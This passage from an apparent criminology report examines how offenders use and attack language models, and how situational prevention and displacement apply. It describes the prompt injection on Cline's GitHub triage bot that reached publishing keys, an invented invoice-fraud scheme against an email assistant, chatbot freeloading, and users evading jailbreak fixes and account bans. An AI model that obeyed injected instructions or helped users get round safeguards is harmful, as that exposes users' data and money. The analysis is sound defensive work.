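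The best-known service, WormGPT, received $28,325 in cryptocurrency in under two months. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT and two rivals, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, but never received access to any of them. After long negotiations, the FraudGPT seller gave security researchers at Cisco Talos a password that didn't work, then asked them to pay cryptocurrency for a program to get past the login page. Sellers of criminal AI can evidently make money without delivering anything, because cheated criminals are unlikely to go to the police.

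Lin and colleagues tested the services they could reach and found that some wrote malicious code that compiled and that antivirus scanners missed. They concluded that people with limited technical skill could now produce complicated attacks. Hughes and colleagues found many people asking for free access to such tools and speculating about them, but no significant evidence that beginners had succeeded with them. The two results are compatible because Lin and colleagues measured what a service could produce when researchers gave it prompts copied from the sellers' advertisements, while Hughes and colleagues looked for people who had got something useful from one.

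By March 2024, only four of the nine services that Lin and colleagues had obtained still worked. Forum discussion of Dark AI began to decline at about the same time. People who said they had developed one well-known product announced that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT, and that anyone could get the same or better results with a known jailbreak. In the first seven months of 2025, Dupont and colleagues counted 27 criminal AI products in 50 threads, but 21 of them came up only once or twice. The security company ReliaQuest says that sellers deal in access to existing models because a good criminal model is expensive to build and hard to keep stable, which is consistent with Allodi's description of attackers as work-averse.

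### Who gains from help with coding

Up to the end of 2025, AI coding tools mostly helped people who could already program. They used chatbots as they had used search engines and cheat sheets, to explain errors or write routine code, often for legitimate jobs. Beginners benefited less because they couldn't tell which part of the code was wrong or what to ask for next. It was also easier for them to use the many tested, ready-made scripts on the forums. Hughes and colleagues saw no credible account of a user finding a new vulnerability with a language model.

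They later extended the study to 10 July 2026, which enlarged the collection to 175,290 threads. They read 575 of these, and a language model had picked 548 of the ones they read, so this part relies even more on the kind of selection they had found misleading.

The main change was that from January 2026 forum users took up Claude for coding in large numbers, as legitimate programmers did. They used it mainly for the ordinary software that an illegal business needs. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Others said they had finished a program with AI, then complained that nobody would pay for it. Prices for software work fell, and Hughes and colleagues describe AI help as a new baseline rather than a gold rush. More people offered services such as removing the watermarks that AI companies put on images, and more scammers sold access to Claude that they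 didn't have. Some users used agents to do dull administrative work or run bots.

This evidence shows what these users did, but it doesn't establish a limit on what AI can do. The Anthropic engineers who got a working exploit overnight were using a model that the company had not put on general sale. A forum beginner using a public chatbot may have had a weaker model and certainly had to get past its safeguards, which many forum users found increasingly difficult.

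### Almost no talk of attacking companies' chatbots

The most important finding for predicting attacks on deployed applications is that Hughes and colleagues found no real discussion of attacking companies' chatbots, apart from comments on news stories. They also found no notable discussion of complex adversarial prompts, and only a little about breaking into websites carelessly built with AI. Their search terms included "prompt" and "LLM", so the search should have caught such threads if they were common.

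The most likely explanation is that there was little to steal. A shop's chatbot that can only answer questions about opening hours gives a criminal nothing to sell. Hughes and colleagues suggest that most companies had not yet managed to fully automate their work with agents, and expect criminal markets to appear once companies do.

The attackers may also have been talking outside the archive, which covers forums that anyone can join and leaves out closed gangs, state groups and people who work alone. Hughes and colleagues reply that a method that worked would have produced guides, tools and services for sale on the open forums by now. This is convincing for methods that are easy to sell, but less so for a gang with a profitable secret, because forum users' experience with blogs and romance scams shows how quickly a method loses value once everyone has it.

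Dupont and colleagues fill part of this gap, since their 21 forums include some that admit members only by invitation or after vetting. They analysed 163 threads from January to July 2025 and rated about a third of them as showing a high level of technical expertise. They too found that offenders were still mostly experimenting, and that AI looked more promising for scams than for writing malware. But 163 threads is a small sample, some of the participants were probably undercover analysts, and skilled criminals have good reason to keep their best ideas to themselves.

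A more awkward counterexample was publicly visible on GitHub, where programmers publish code. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the site for projects that turn the free model access built into a product into a general service for other programs. They found 513, drawing on 64 AI services. They also describe Chipotlai Max, which uses the customer-support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle to run a coding assistant. In another case they cite, an operator pooled promotional credits from Amazon's cloud service and advertised cheap access to Claude.

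Many of the projects can run on free accounts that the user opened legitimately, so most of this is not strictly stolen model access, but the gain is much the same because the user still gets to use a model at somebody else's expense. Of the 62 services whose terms Hou and colleagues could read, 58 explicitly banned at least one of the practices involved. About a fifth of the routes that the projects used to reach a model could choose or switch between accounts, which lets a user combine several free allowances. Developers created 93% of the projects in 2026, but the growth may be less sudden than it looks, because a GitHub search can't find old projects that their owners have deleted.

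The people who write such programs publish them openly and probably don't think of themselves as criminals, so a study of cybercrime forums would miss nearly all of them. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the real innovation may be happening in other communities, such as those of AI enthusiasts. The first person to misuse a customer-service chatbot may well be a programmer who wants free computing.

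### Cost or culture?

The rational-choice account can explain most of what the forum users did. They used AI where it made a working business cheaper to run, ignored it where a ready-made script was good enough, and lost interest in products that didn't work. Hughes and colleagues put more weight on how offenders learn and on what their community values. In criminology's social learning theory, people become offenders by learning both the techniques of crime and the attitudes that excuse it from others who already commit it. A chatbot can teach a beginner to hack, but it doesn't provide the company and reputation that beginners on a hacking forum want as much as instructions.

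New methods also spread slowly among criminals. Criminal businesses have no outside investors, can't trust their suppliers, and may lose their best people to legitimate technology firms. Once a method works, others tend to copy it instead of looking for a better one. Dupont and colleagues add that people adopt an innovation more readily if they can try it cheaply and see others succeed with it. Both are hard among strangers who cheat one another and hide their successes.

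The two accounts overlap considerably, since learning takes time and rational offenders take that time into account. Comparing the accounts requires a narrow version of rational choice in which offenders weigh only money, effort and the risk of punishment, not status or companionship. The accounts then differ in at least three ways.

The two explanations predict different speeds of adoption. If offenders respond only to profit, a profitable method should spread as soon as people know about it. If they learn from one another, it should spread between friends and within forums, and may go unused elsewhere for years. The early evidence favours the profit explanation, at least for simple uses. Discussion of generating articles with AI peaked soon after ChatGPT's release and then declined. Hughes and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the method worked and became routine.

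Offenders who care only about profit should drop a useless tool once they have tried it. Hughes and colleagues think that much of the talk about Dark AI was instead a shared pastime, like the trivial hacking tools that beginners have long bought to feel part of the scene. If so, it could continue even if nobody made money from it. Interest fell after early 2024, as a pure profit motive would predict, but some of the products kept circulating, and users kept recommending them to newcomers while saying little about using them. Newcomers who believed the advertising would produce the same pattern, so this is weak evidence for either explanation.

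The clearest difference is between groups with the same tools but different values. In 2026 AI help was normal on forums devoted to fraud and making money. It remained controversial on the more code-focused forums, where users claimed they could spot AI-written code by its style. Pride in craft can explain this contrast, but the price of the tools alone can't, because they cost the same on both. There may still be a commercial reason. Dupont and colleagues quote a seller who stressed in advertising a program that it wasn't AI-generated, which suggests that some buyers will pay more for human work.

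A better test would follow one method across several forums. Suppose a respected member of one forum posts a demonstration of a profitable attack on a company's AI agent, and members of the other forums read about it in the news the same day. If costs determine who tries the attack, attempts should rise by about the same amount among similarly skilled members of every forum, whereas if social learning does, they should rise first and most in the forum whose members trust the person who posted it.

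## What makes an application an easy target, and how to make it a harder one

A thief has much more reason to attack an agent that pays a shop's suppliers than a chatbot that answers questions about its opening hours, even if both use the same model. In routine activity theory, a target's appeal depends on its value, inertia, visibility and access, and Ife and colleagues think all four apply to cybercrime. For example, intruders search stolen email accounts for words such as "bank" and "money" to find out what an account is worth.

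### Five features of an easy target

An application built on a language model is an easier target if it reads text from strangers, holds private data or money, acts without anyone's approval, has many users, and lets an attacker practise cheaply. Reading strangers' text gives attackers access, and the data or money makes the target valuable. Acting without approval removes most of the inertia, because the agent can send out the stolen data or money itself. Having many users makes the application more visible and lets one method reach more victims. Burglars have no real equivalent of cheap practice, because they can't rent an identical house to rehearse in.

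| Feature | Public question-answering bot | Email assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads text from strangers | Yes, but the stranger is usually the user | Yes, in incoming messages | Yes, in web pages, bug reports and other people's code |
| Holds private data or money | Little, apart from free use of the model | Correspondence, invoices, password-reset links | Source code, and often keys to other systems |
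| Acts without approval | Usually only replies | Depends on whether it can send or only draft | Often runs commands by itself |
| Widely used | Each company sets up its own | One product may serve millions | One product may serve millions |
| Cheap to practise on | Yes, on the target itself | Yes, on the attacker's own account | Yes, on the attacker's own copy |

The bot is the easiest of the three to reach, but it offers attackers the least. That fits the lack of discussion of company chatbots on crime forums. It also fits the one use programmers did find for Chipotle's support bot, which was as a source of free computing.

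In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Willison (2025) warns that an attacker can steal data from any agent that has access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send information out. An email assistant that can send messages has all three. Meta's security researchers based their "Agents Rule of Two" on this warning, under which an unsupervised agent should have at most two such features at once.

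Coding agents often have all three as well. AgentWiki's *lethal trifecta* describes an attack on Cline, a coding tool whose developers used an AI bot to sort problem reports on the code-sharing site GitHub. An attacker put an instruction in the title of a report and got from the bot to the developers' publishing keys, which led to a malicious release of the software. Users are also giving these agents more freedom. Willison notes that in 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for its agent Claude Code on several paid plans. In this mode, the agent asks for permission less often.

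The coding agent is probably the best target of the three for a skilled intruder, since one stolen key can let the intruder reach everyone who installs the software. A fraudster may still prefer the email assistant, because fraudsters already know how to make money from false invoices.

### Making an attack more work

Clarke's programme for reducing opportunities for crime now has five strategies. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention* lists examples of each: steering locks raise the effort a crime takes, street lighting raises the offender's risk, removable car radios reduce the reward, separate enclosures for rival football fans reduce provocation, and signed customs declarations remove excuses.

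Under the attacker's rule, an attempt is worthwhile if N(pG − c − qS) − F > V. A defender can make an attempt less worthwhile by reducing the number of targets (N), the chance of success (p) or the gain (G), or by raising the cost per target (c), the expected punishment (qS) or the fixed cost (F).

Requiring a person to approve payments is a simple way to make an attack take more effort. If an agent needs a person's consent to pay a new bank account, the attacker has to fool the person as well as the model, so p falls. Approvals also take honest users' attention, and someone who has to approve forty things a day will soon stop reading them. It makes sense to save approval for actions that are rare and hard to undo.

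Software can do some of this checking. *The Long Con on the Web* (2026) describes an attacker who defrauds a coding agent by publishing several pages of sound technical help and then one that persuades the agent to install something harmful. In the case study, a check on the final action stops the fraud because the source is external, the change is unnecessary and nobody has authorised that supplier. The check works without spotting suspicious wording, which an attacker can always improve. But this is one constructed case, and such a check would also block some unusual requests that the user wanted.

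Some evidence from ordinary software links more protection to less crime. Ife and colleagues cite research in which attackers broke back into outdated WordPress sites twice as often as into updated ones. Owners who update their sites are probably more careful in other ways too, so updating may not explain the whole difference.

A developer can also keep a new tool away from offenders for a while, much as some places restrict the sale of spray paint to juveniles. In November 2026, Anthropic was holding back general release of its new frontier models until it had improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests. Its chief executive, Amodei, explained that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). In *We Must Pace the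 Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that whether people can misuse a model depends on its safeguards and on how its developer tests them.

Delaying a release postpones a fall in the attacker's costs, c and F. It also makes every honest customer wait, and Amodei describes such delays as costly to the company. Nobody can tell how many attempts this delay prevented, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released the models with the weaker classifiers. The benefit shrinks once offenders can get a comparable model elsewhere.

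### How much do safeguards reduce the help a fraudster gets?

The fraud study by Mai and colleagues gives a rough answer. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, developed the test with police and policy officials. They wrote three versions of each of the three frauds: one for an offender without technical skills, one for an offender with technical skills, and one for an organised group.

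Each sequence of prompts contained a request and a follow-up for every stage of the fraud. Half of the sequences stated a criminal purpose and half gave an innocent one. Fixed prompts make the models easy to compare but leave out a real offender's ability to adapt. Twelve of the fourteen models had their developers' usual safeguards, and the other two were freely available models that somebody had retrained to stop refusing.

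Another model, GPT-4.1, graded each answer on two six-point scales. The first measured how usable the answer was: 1 for a refusal, 2 for generic information, 3 for a draft that needed work, 4 for material ready to use, and 5 or 6 for a tool that could do part of the fraud itself. On this scale, GPT-4.1 agreed with human experts slightly less than they agreed with one another (0.72 against 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). The second scale compared the information with what experts estimated a person could find by searching the web, though nobody ran the searches. GPT-4.1 rated 67.5% of answers no better than basic search results.

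The study's overall rate of ready-to-use answers includes the two retrained models, which made up about one in fifteen of the model configurations tested. Without them, the rate is a little over 4%, about a fifth of the rate for the retrained models.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the retrained models were not copies of the safeguarded ones, but greater ability is unlikely to explain the gap. A small version of Llama gave the most usable help, averaging 3.26 on innocently worded requests, while the much more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.45. The choice of model made more difference than the wording of the request or the type of fraud, and the offender's apparent skill made hardly any.

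Safeguards raise c for a fraudster, who has to write more of the material or find another model. The extra work may be modest, since even the retrained models usually gave fraudsters nothing ready to use. Mai and colleagues didn't measure how often the safeguards turn away honest people, such as a bank's trainers who need a sample scam. Very few answers reached the top two levels, but the models were older and had no tools to act with, so this result is weak evidence of what current agents could do.

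### Making an attack riskier

Identity checks and account bans both raise the risk to an offender. A check makes a user easier to trace, which raises q, the chance of punishment. A ban is a mild punishment, but it can be quick and fairly certain, and *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) notes that criminologists generally find certainty matters more than severity. The forum users who imagined an investigator watching their chats were already responding to this kind of risk, whether or not it was real.

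Bans and identity checks also raise the attacker's costs, especially in combination with rate limits, which cap how much one account can do. If an account costs a to replace and lasts for L messages, each message costs the attacker an extra a/L. Suppose a free account takes five cents' worth of effort to open and lasts for 1,000 messages. The extra cost is a negligible two-hundredth of a cent per message. If an identity check raises the replacement cost to $20 and the company bans each account after 100 messages, the extra cost is 20 cents per message. A scammer who makes $50 from each victim would then need one more victim in every 250 messages to cover it. Bans are much less effective when accounts are free, since a user can switch to another one, as some of the freeloading projects on GitHub allow.

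These measures also harm honest users. Rate limits interrupt heavy users, identity checks exclude people who lack documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous, and some bans fall on people who did nothing wrong. If a service has a million users, 1,000 of them offenders, and its detector catches 90% of offenders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it would flag 900 offenders and 9,990 honest users. Such a service would need a person to review cases, or a milder first response such as a temporary limit.

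Ife and colleagues cite research showing that criminals route many of their payments through banks with poor security. This is indirect evidence that checks deter offenders, but it also suggests that some offenders go to banks without checks instead.

None of this does much against indirect prompt injection. Someone who sends a malicious email to an assistant's owner doesn't need an account with the assistant's developer, except perhaps to practise on, so the developer may have no account to ban other than the victim's.

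### Leaving less to steal

Narrow permissions reduce what an attacker can gain. An assistant that sorts invoices doesn't need to see password-reset messages, and Cline's report-sorting bot had no obvious need for a route to the publishing keys. Developers can also cap daily spending, make keys expire after an hour, or restrict a restaurant's chatbot to short answers about food so that nobody wants to use it as a free coding assistant.

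These measures lower G even when the attack on the model succeeds. In the earlier example of data theft by planted web pages, cutting the value of the data to a tenth meant the attacker had to succeed ten times as often to break even. Ife and colleagues give backups as an older example of the same strategy, because a ransomware victim with a good copy of the files has less reason to pay. The reasoning is strong, but it doesn't measure how attackers respond to narrower permissions on agents.

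Each permission removed from an agent makes it less useful, because people use agents to look across their email, calendar and files. A user who keeps running into limits may grant every permission at once, which leaves a weaker defence than moderate restrictions would have.

### Provocations and excuses

Some people attempt an attack because they are irritated or because they enjoy copying somebody else. Cornish and Clarke's list includes repairing vandalism quickly. The equivalent here is to fix an embarrassing chatbot failure before hundreds of people try to reproduce the screenshot. This lowers G for a prankster, who gains amusement from the attack. It takes some of the developer's staff time, and a hurried fix may block harmless questions. AI companies could also respect website owners' requests not to copy their pages. Some of the owners who hide instructions to keep AI systems away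 might not have done so if a polite request had worked. But the users of those systems would lose access to some pages.

Removing excuses means making it harder for people to tell themselves they are doing nothing wrong. A service could show a short warning when someone starts using its support bot to write software, and offer students a cheap legitimate plan. The warning would slightly annoy anyone who triggers it by accident, and the cheap plan costs the company revenue. Banning freeloading in the terms of service evidently isn't enough, since nearly all the services in the freeloading study did so.

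Cornish and Clarke, in *A Reply to Wortley's Critique of Situational Crime Prevention*, doubt that either strategy does much against committed offenders. They added provocations to the list in response to criticism from the psychologist Richard Wortley, but insist that offenders "are not clockwork toys waiting to be motivated". Appeals to conscience work mainly on beginners and on what they call mundane offenders, otherwise law-abiding people who commit ambiguous offences. The programmer with the restaurant's chatbot fits this description. Professional fraudsters decided long ago that they were willing to commit fraud, so a warning won't deter them unless it also makes them think somebody is watching. Petty or unenforceable rules can provoke people into breaking them, which is a reason to keep refusals short and free of lectures.

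### Invoice fraud through an email assistant

Suppose a small company lets an AI assistant read its email, match invoices to orders and pay suppliers. An attacker poses as a supplier and sends an invoice with new bank details, hoping the assistant will pay it. The script might run as follows.

| Step in the fraud | Measure that could interrupt it | Effect on the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Find companies that use the assistant and learn who supplies them | Keep supplier lists and payment arrangements private | Higher c |
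| Write a convincing invoice and message | Model safeguards and account bans | Higher c |
| Practise on a copy of the assistant | Identity checks, rate limits and bans | Higher F |
| Get the message into the mailbox | Spam filters and checks on the sender's address | Lower p |
| Have the assistant accept the new bank details | No permission to change supplier records | Lower p |
| Have the assistant pay | A person's approval for any new account, and a spending cap | Lower p and G |
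| Move the money before the bank recalls it | A delay on first payments, and identity checks by the bank | Lower G, higher q |
| Repeat the fraud elsewhere | Prompt reports to the assistant's developer and the bank | Lower N |

Safeguards on the model that writes the invoice are probably among the weakest of these measures, because an invoice is an ordinary document and a request for one need not look criminal. Mai and colleagues found that, of their three frauds, models helped most with impersonating chief executives, which is the closest to this one.

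Having the owner approve the payment is a much stronger defence, provided the owner sees the right information. An assistant that has read the attacker's email may write a summary that the attacker has influenced, so the approval screen should take the bank details straight from the payment system. The owner should then check them by phoning the supplier on a number the company already has, because the number on the invoice may be the attacker's.

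Some invented figures show how much this could matter. The attacker writes to 2,000 companies at a cost of £1 each, after spending £3,000 on preparation, and could earn £2,000 doing something else. Half of the messages get past the filters, and the assistant pays 2% of those, which makes 20 payments. The banks recall 16 of them. If the attacker keeps £4,000 from each of the other four, after the money mule's share, the income is £16,000 and the profit £11,000. (The average loss from this kind of impersonation is over £10,000, according to a figure that Mai and colleagues cite.)

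Now suppose approval stops 80% of the payments, so four get through instead of 20. After recalls, the attacker can expect 0.8 successes, worth £3,200, and the campaign loses £1,800.

Adding more measures should help further, although less than it would if they failed independently. Three independent checks that each miss 20% of attacks would together miss only 0.8%, but two filters built on the same model will tend to miss the same messages. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* mentions an earlier simulation by its authors in which layered controls on agents reduced incidents more than any single control did. This is only mild evidence for layering, because the result depends on the simulation's assumptions.

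### Is a safeguard useless if someone can beat it?

Security researchers often dismiss a safeguard once somebody has found a way around it. They are right in some cases, such as when an attacker needs only one success and can make unlimited free attempts. A filter that stops 99% of attempts is then a poor defence. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one in 300 gets through is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A state agency trying to get into one official's mailbox may well make that many attempts.

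For the invoice fraudster, by contrast, the attack was no longer worth attempting, even though one in five fraudulent payments still got past the approval step. An imperfect safeguard can prevent attempts whenever it pushes the expected profit below what the attacker could expect from their next-best option.

How much a safeguard deters a mass attacker depends on whether they have to beat it once or for every target. Someone who finds a way past a model's refusals can publish it, and others can then use it with almost no effort until the developer responds. Refusals therefore add to F, which a mass attacker spreads over thousands of victims. An attacker has to get past a phone call to the supplier separately at each company, so the call reduces the return from every target, however many there are.

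Attackers also have to notice an obstacle before it can deter them, which is why Ife and colleagues write of raising the *perceived* effort and risk. If the fraudster doesn't know about the approval step, they will still send all 2,000 messages. The companies lose less money, but the number of attempts stays the same until the fraudster sees how few payments arrive. Attackers do look for some defences. Much malicious software, for example, detects when it is running on a researcher's test machine and shuts down to avoid analysis.

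For the same reason, a safeguard that the developer builds into every copy of an assistant should deter more attempts than one that a single careful customer switches on. Attackers can discover the built-in safeguard while practising on their own copy, but they can't see the customer's private setting and have little reason to look for it when there are 2,000 companies on the list.

Even a visible and costly safeguard won't reduce fraud much if the attacker has an equally good alternative. The fraudster could send the same invoice to companies where a busy clerk pays the bills. If that earns £10,000, V is £10,000, and a safeguard that cuts the expected profit from attacking assistants by just over £1,000 is enough to make the fraudster send the invoices to clerks instead.

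## Where attackers go when one route is blocked

An invoice fraudster who gives up on AI assistants may try to defraud busy clerks instead. This shift to another target is called displacement, and the value of a safeguard depends on how much of it occurs. If every blocked attempt were made somewhere else, a company that protected its chatbot would only be diverting fraudsters to a competitor.

### Six ways to move

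Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* lists five forms of displacement and mentions a sixth. Each has an equivalent for language models:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Place | A user banned by one company opens an account with another |
| Time | A fraudster sends the false invoice on Friday evening, when the person who checks payments is in a hurry to leave |
| Target | The fraudster writes to clerks instead of AI assistants |
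| Method | A user whose jailbreak has stopped working splits the request into harmless-looking questions |
| Offence | A reseller who can no longer steal model access takes money for access that doesn't exist |
| Offender | Police arrest a reseller, and a rival takes over the customers |

The Center calls the last one replacement and doesn't really count it as displacement, because the arrested reseller hasn't moved anywhere. Place and target are harder to tell apart online than on a street, since a company's chatbot can be both.

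Some displacement is an improvement. The Center calls displacement benign if the new crimes are fewer or less serious, or fall on people better able to bear them, and malign if they make matters worse. A freeloader who moves from one company's free trial to another's does little extra harm, but one who moves from free trials to a stolen key harms a new victim, the key's owner, who will be billed for the use.

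Crime can also fall in places that nobody protected. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, argue that researchers overlooked this effect because they were preoccupied with displacement. They suggest that offenders may not know how far the extra risk extends, and may exaggerate how far the crime's rewards have fallen relative to the effort. If one company starts banning romance scammers, for example, scammers on a rival's chatbot may assume that the rival is watching too. The forum users who believed that OpenAI and Anthropic were helping the police may have become warier of other chatbots, though Dupont and colleagues didn't measure this.

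### How often crime moves

Most of the evidence on displacement comes from physical crime. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of opportunity reduction. The evaluators had checked for movement 574 times in all, often looking for several forms in the same project. They saw signs of displacement in 26% of the checks and signs of diffusion in 27%. Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks down 572 of the checks by form:

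| Form | Checks | Displacement seen | Diffusion seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

The near-tie between displacement and diffusion depends heavily on the first row. In the other 300 checks, evaluators saw displacement 28% of the time and diffusion 17%. Attackers on language models can easily change their method or target, so the lower rows are probably the better guide, though they have the least data.

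These percentages measure how often some crime moved, not how much. Only 13 of the studies had good enough data to compare the crime that moved to nearby places with the crime prevented at the original one. On average, less crime moved than the projects prevented, so they still reduced crime overall.

The COPS Office's *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for American police, describes several weaknesses in the review. Guerette and Bowers counted any evidence "consistent with" displacement, and many of the evaluations were too weakly designed to establish it. About half of the more than 200 evaluations they started with had not looked for displacement at all. The guide adds that some displacement is undetectable, because offenders may move to another police force's area or switch to a crime that is harder to detect, such as internet fraud. An effort to reduce burglary would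 therefore have looked successful even if the burglars had taken up online scams.

Still, displacement is not always complete. In Sweden, new identity checks greatly reduced cheque fraud, and researchers found no sign that offenders had switched to any of the crimes they considered likely alternatives. After police closed streets and stepped up patrols in a London red-light area, many of the women working there gave up prostitution because it was no longer an easy way to make money.

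According to the Center, displacement depends mainly on how motivated offenders are, what else they know how to do, and whether other opportunities are close by. Career criminals and people who need the money are more likely to move than people who took an easy opportunity. Offenders also prefer places and methods they already know, so they are less likely to move as the distance grows.

Online, the distance between a blocked route and another is mostly the skill and effort needed to switch. Someone blocked by one chatbot can try the same prompt on another within minutes. Running a model at home takes suitable hardware and some technical knowledge, and attacking an AI agent takes different skills. A programmer who can no longer use a restaurant's chatbot for free computing will probably stop or find another free service, while a professional fraudster has more reason to keep looking.

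### Police raids on attack-for-hire websites

The best-measured online case involves booters, websites that let unskilled customers knock someone offline by flooding their connection with traffic. Prices start at a few dollars a month, and typical customers include teenagers disrupting school exams or online games. In December 2022, American, British and Dutch police began the largest operation against these sites so far. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues worked with the police and measured the effects in *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025).

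In the first wave, police took 49 web addresses from 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then in operation. Twenty-five of the 48 came back, usually under almost the same name, and half of those 25 did so within 19 hours. In May 2023 police took 13 addresses from 11 booters, nine of which they had hit in the first wave, and all 11 came back.

Customers were slower to return than the sites, and the new domains drew 80–90% fewer visitors than the old ones. To see where people went, the researchers ran the page that replaced the seized sites and recorded more than 650,000 IP addresses there. About a quarter of them visited more than one seized or police-run site, which suggests that many customers already knew of an alternative. An IP address isn't the same as a person, so the true share could be higher or lower. The British police had prepared for this by setting up fake booters,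 which warned people who registered that they were breaking the law.

Vu and colleagues compared records from decoy machines, records from a network security company, and the booters' own published totals. The first wave cut attacks worldwide by 20–40%, and the second had little effect. The overall fall lasted about six weeks at most. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) found in *DDoS Hide & Seek* that an earlier operation, the seizure of 15 booters in December 2018, also reduced attack traffic only temporarily.

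Attacks fell at first, as predicted, but two months later the total was back to normal. This looks worse for prevention than the evidence on physical crime, and it fits poorly with the prediction that blocking a route moves only some of the attempts. However, the police didn't keep the route blocked. Half of the sites had never closed, and a seized one could reopen by buying a new address. The recovery therefore includes both customers who moved to another booter and customers whose old booter reopened, and the totals don't show how much each group contributed.

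Earlier measures had displaced booters in more recognisable ways. When PayPal closed their accounts, their revenue fell and they switched to cryptocurrency. When the largest hacking forum banned their advertisements, the booters moved to chat channels on Discord and Telegram. The cheapest measure may have been one of the most effective while it lasted. From December 2017 to June 2018, British police spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning people looking for booters that using one was a crime. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months, while attacks on other countries continued to rise. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped.

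Resellers of model access resemble booters because a banned reseller can quickly start again under a new name. A company's safeguards on its own model stay in place, so the booter results probably overstate how quickly users blocked by them would resume their attacks. Seizing a website would not stop people from using a model they have already downloaded.

### Measuring how much crime moved

Bowers and Johnson published a simple measure of displacement in 2003, the weighted displacement quotient. It compares three places: the protected one (R), one where displaced crime might go (D), and a control that the protection shouldn't affect (C). With *b* for the count before and *a* for the count after,

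WDQ = (Da/Ca − Db/Cb) / (Ra/Ca − Rb/Cb)

The quotient divides the change at the place where crime might have gone by the change at the protected place, with both changes measured relative to the control. If the protection has worked, the denominator is negative, so a rise in crime at the other place makes the quotient negative.

Suppose a company adds a safeguard, and incidents on its chatbot fall from 100 to 60 a month. At other companies they rise from 50 to 62, and the control stays at 100. The quotient is

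(0.62 − 0.50) / (0.60 − 1.00) = 0.12 / −0.40 = −0.30

Incidents fell by 40 at the protected company and rose by 12 elsewhere, so about 30% of the fall was displaced and there were 28 fewer incidents overall. Displacement is measured by dividing the change elsewhere by the change at the protected company. A result of −1 would mean that displacement cancelled the whole gain, and a result below −1 would mean that the safeguard increased total incidents. A positive result would mean diffusion, in which incidents also fall elsewhere.

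The COPS Office's guide works through a real project in Lancashire, England, where crime fell from 207 to 110 in a deprived neighbourhood and from 178 to 157 in the surrounding area, while it rose from 308 to 318 in the control area. The guide mistakenly gives the quotient as 0.411, but its own figures produce 0.26. The surrounding area therefore benefited about a quarter as much as the neighbourhood itself.

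The quotient is reliable only if the control is. Suppose the control in the invented example had risen from 100 to 120 because misuse was growing everywhere. Growth alone would then have raised the other companies' count from 50 to 60, close to the actual 62, and the quotient would be −0.03 instead of −0.30. Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing*, warns that the measure can identify possible displacement but not its absolute size. The 30% therefore describes the counts and doesn't prove that 12 incidents moved.

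Nobody can yet calculate the quotient for language models, because all three counts are missing. A company knows only about the misuse it detects, and a better filter can raise the number of detections while attempts are falling. Misuse might also move to models that people run on their own computers, where nobody collects reports of it. Companies would also have to agree on what to count, since one scammer may use five accounts and send 10,000 prompts.

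The control may be the hardest to find. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* calls for one that resembles the protected place but that neither the protection nor any other new measure could have affected. The large AI companies may be hard to use as controls for one another because they keep changing their safeguards and releasing new models, and their users swap advice on the same forums. A company could instead turn on a new filter for a random half of its accounts and use the other half as the control, but a determined user would switch accounts.

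Prices may be easier to observe than incidents. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what people charge for fake nude pictures as a rough measure of whether safeguards on image generators work. When safeguards make the pictures harder to produce, sellers should be able to charge more. Prices also depend on demand and competition, so a price rise would show that something had changed, but not where buyers or sellers had gone.

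### What forum users did when jailbreaks stopped working

Without counts, the best evidence on whether attackers switch models when one is blocked is what users say. In the forum posts that Hughes and colleagues studied, users described early success with jailbreaks, then widespread frustration after late 2024. New methods became hard to find, and most stopped working within a week. Many users reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, had weaker safeguards than the American ones.

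Forum users then discussed open models, which anyone can download and run offline. A jailbreak for one of these keeps working because the developer can't update a copy on somebody else's computer. But the models that forum users could run were generally much less capable. They were also slow and needed powerful hardware, and users had to download a new model to get any improvement.

Jailbreaking hosted models, which run on the developers' own computers, was still a major concern on the forums in the first half of 2026, but the methods had become more elaborate. Some needed several programs and more than one model working together, which probably made each use more expensive and harder to set up.

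Other users bought accounts from resellers or asked for help getting round bans, as earlier users had done with social media accounts. Many buyers wanted a cheap premium account because they kept reaching their usage limits, which has little to do with refusals. From January 2026, users also talked more about phone farms, which are racks of phones that each look like a separate customer, and about routing traffic through other people's home connections. They used both to get round technology companies' per-device limits.

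Users discussed new prompts first, then similar chatbots, and only later models they had to install themselves, which is roughly what the criminologists' point about familiarity would predict. But because Hughes and colleagues followed discussions rather than individuals, the people exchanging tips on offline models may not be the ones who had complained about jailbreaks, and the study can't show how many frustrated users lost interest. The complaints may also exaggerate the difficulty of jailbreaking, because someone with a working jailbreak has good reason not to post it where the developer will see it.

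Many users had no reason to switch to another route, because they wanted routine coding help, which doesn't require a jailbreak even when the program is for an illegal business. Stronger refusals would hardly affect them.

### Is it a gain if attackers move to worse tools?

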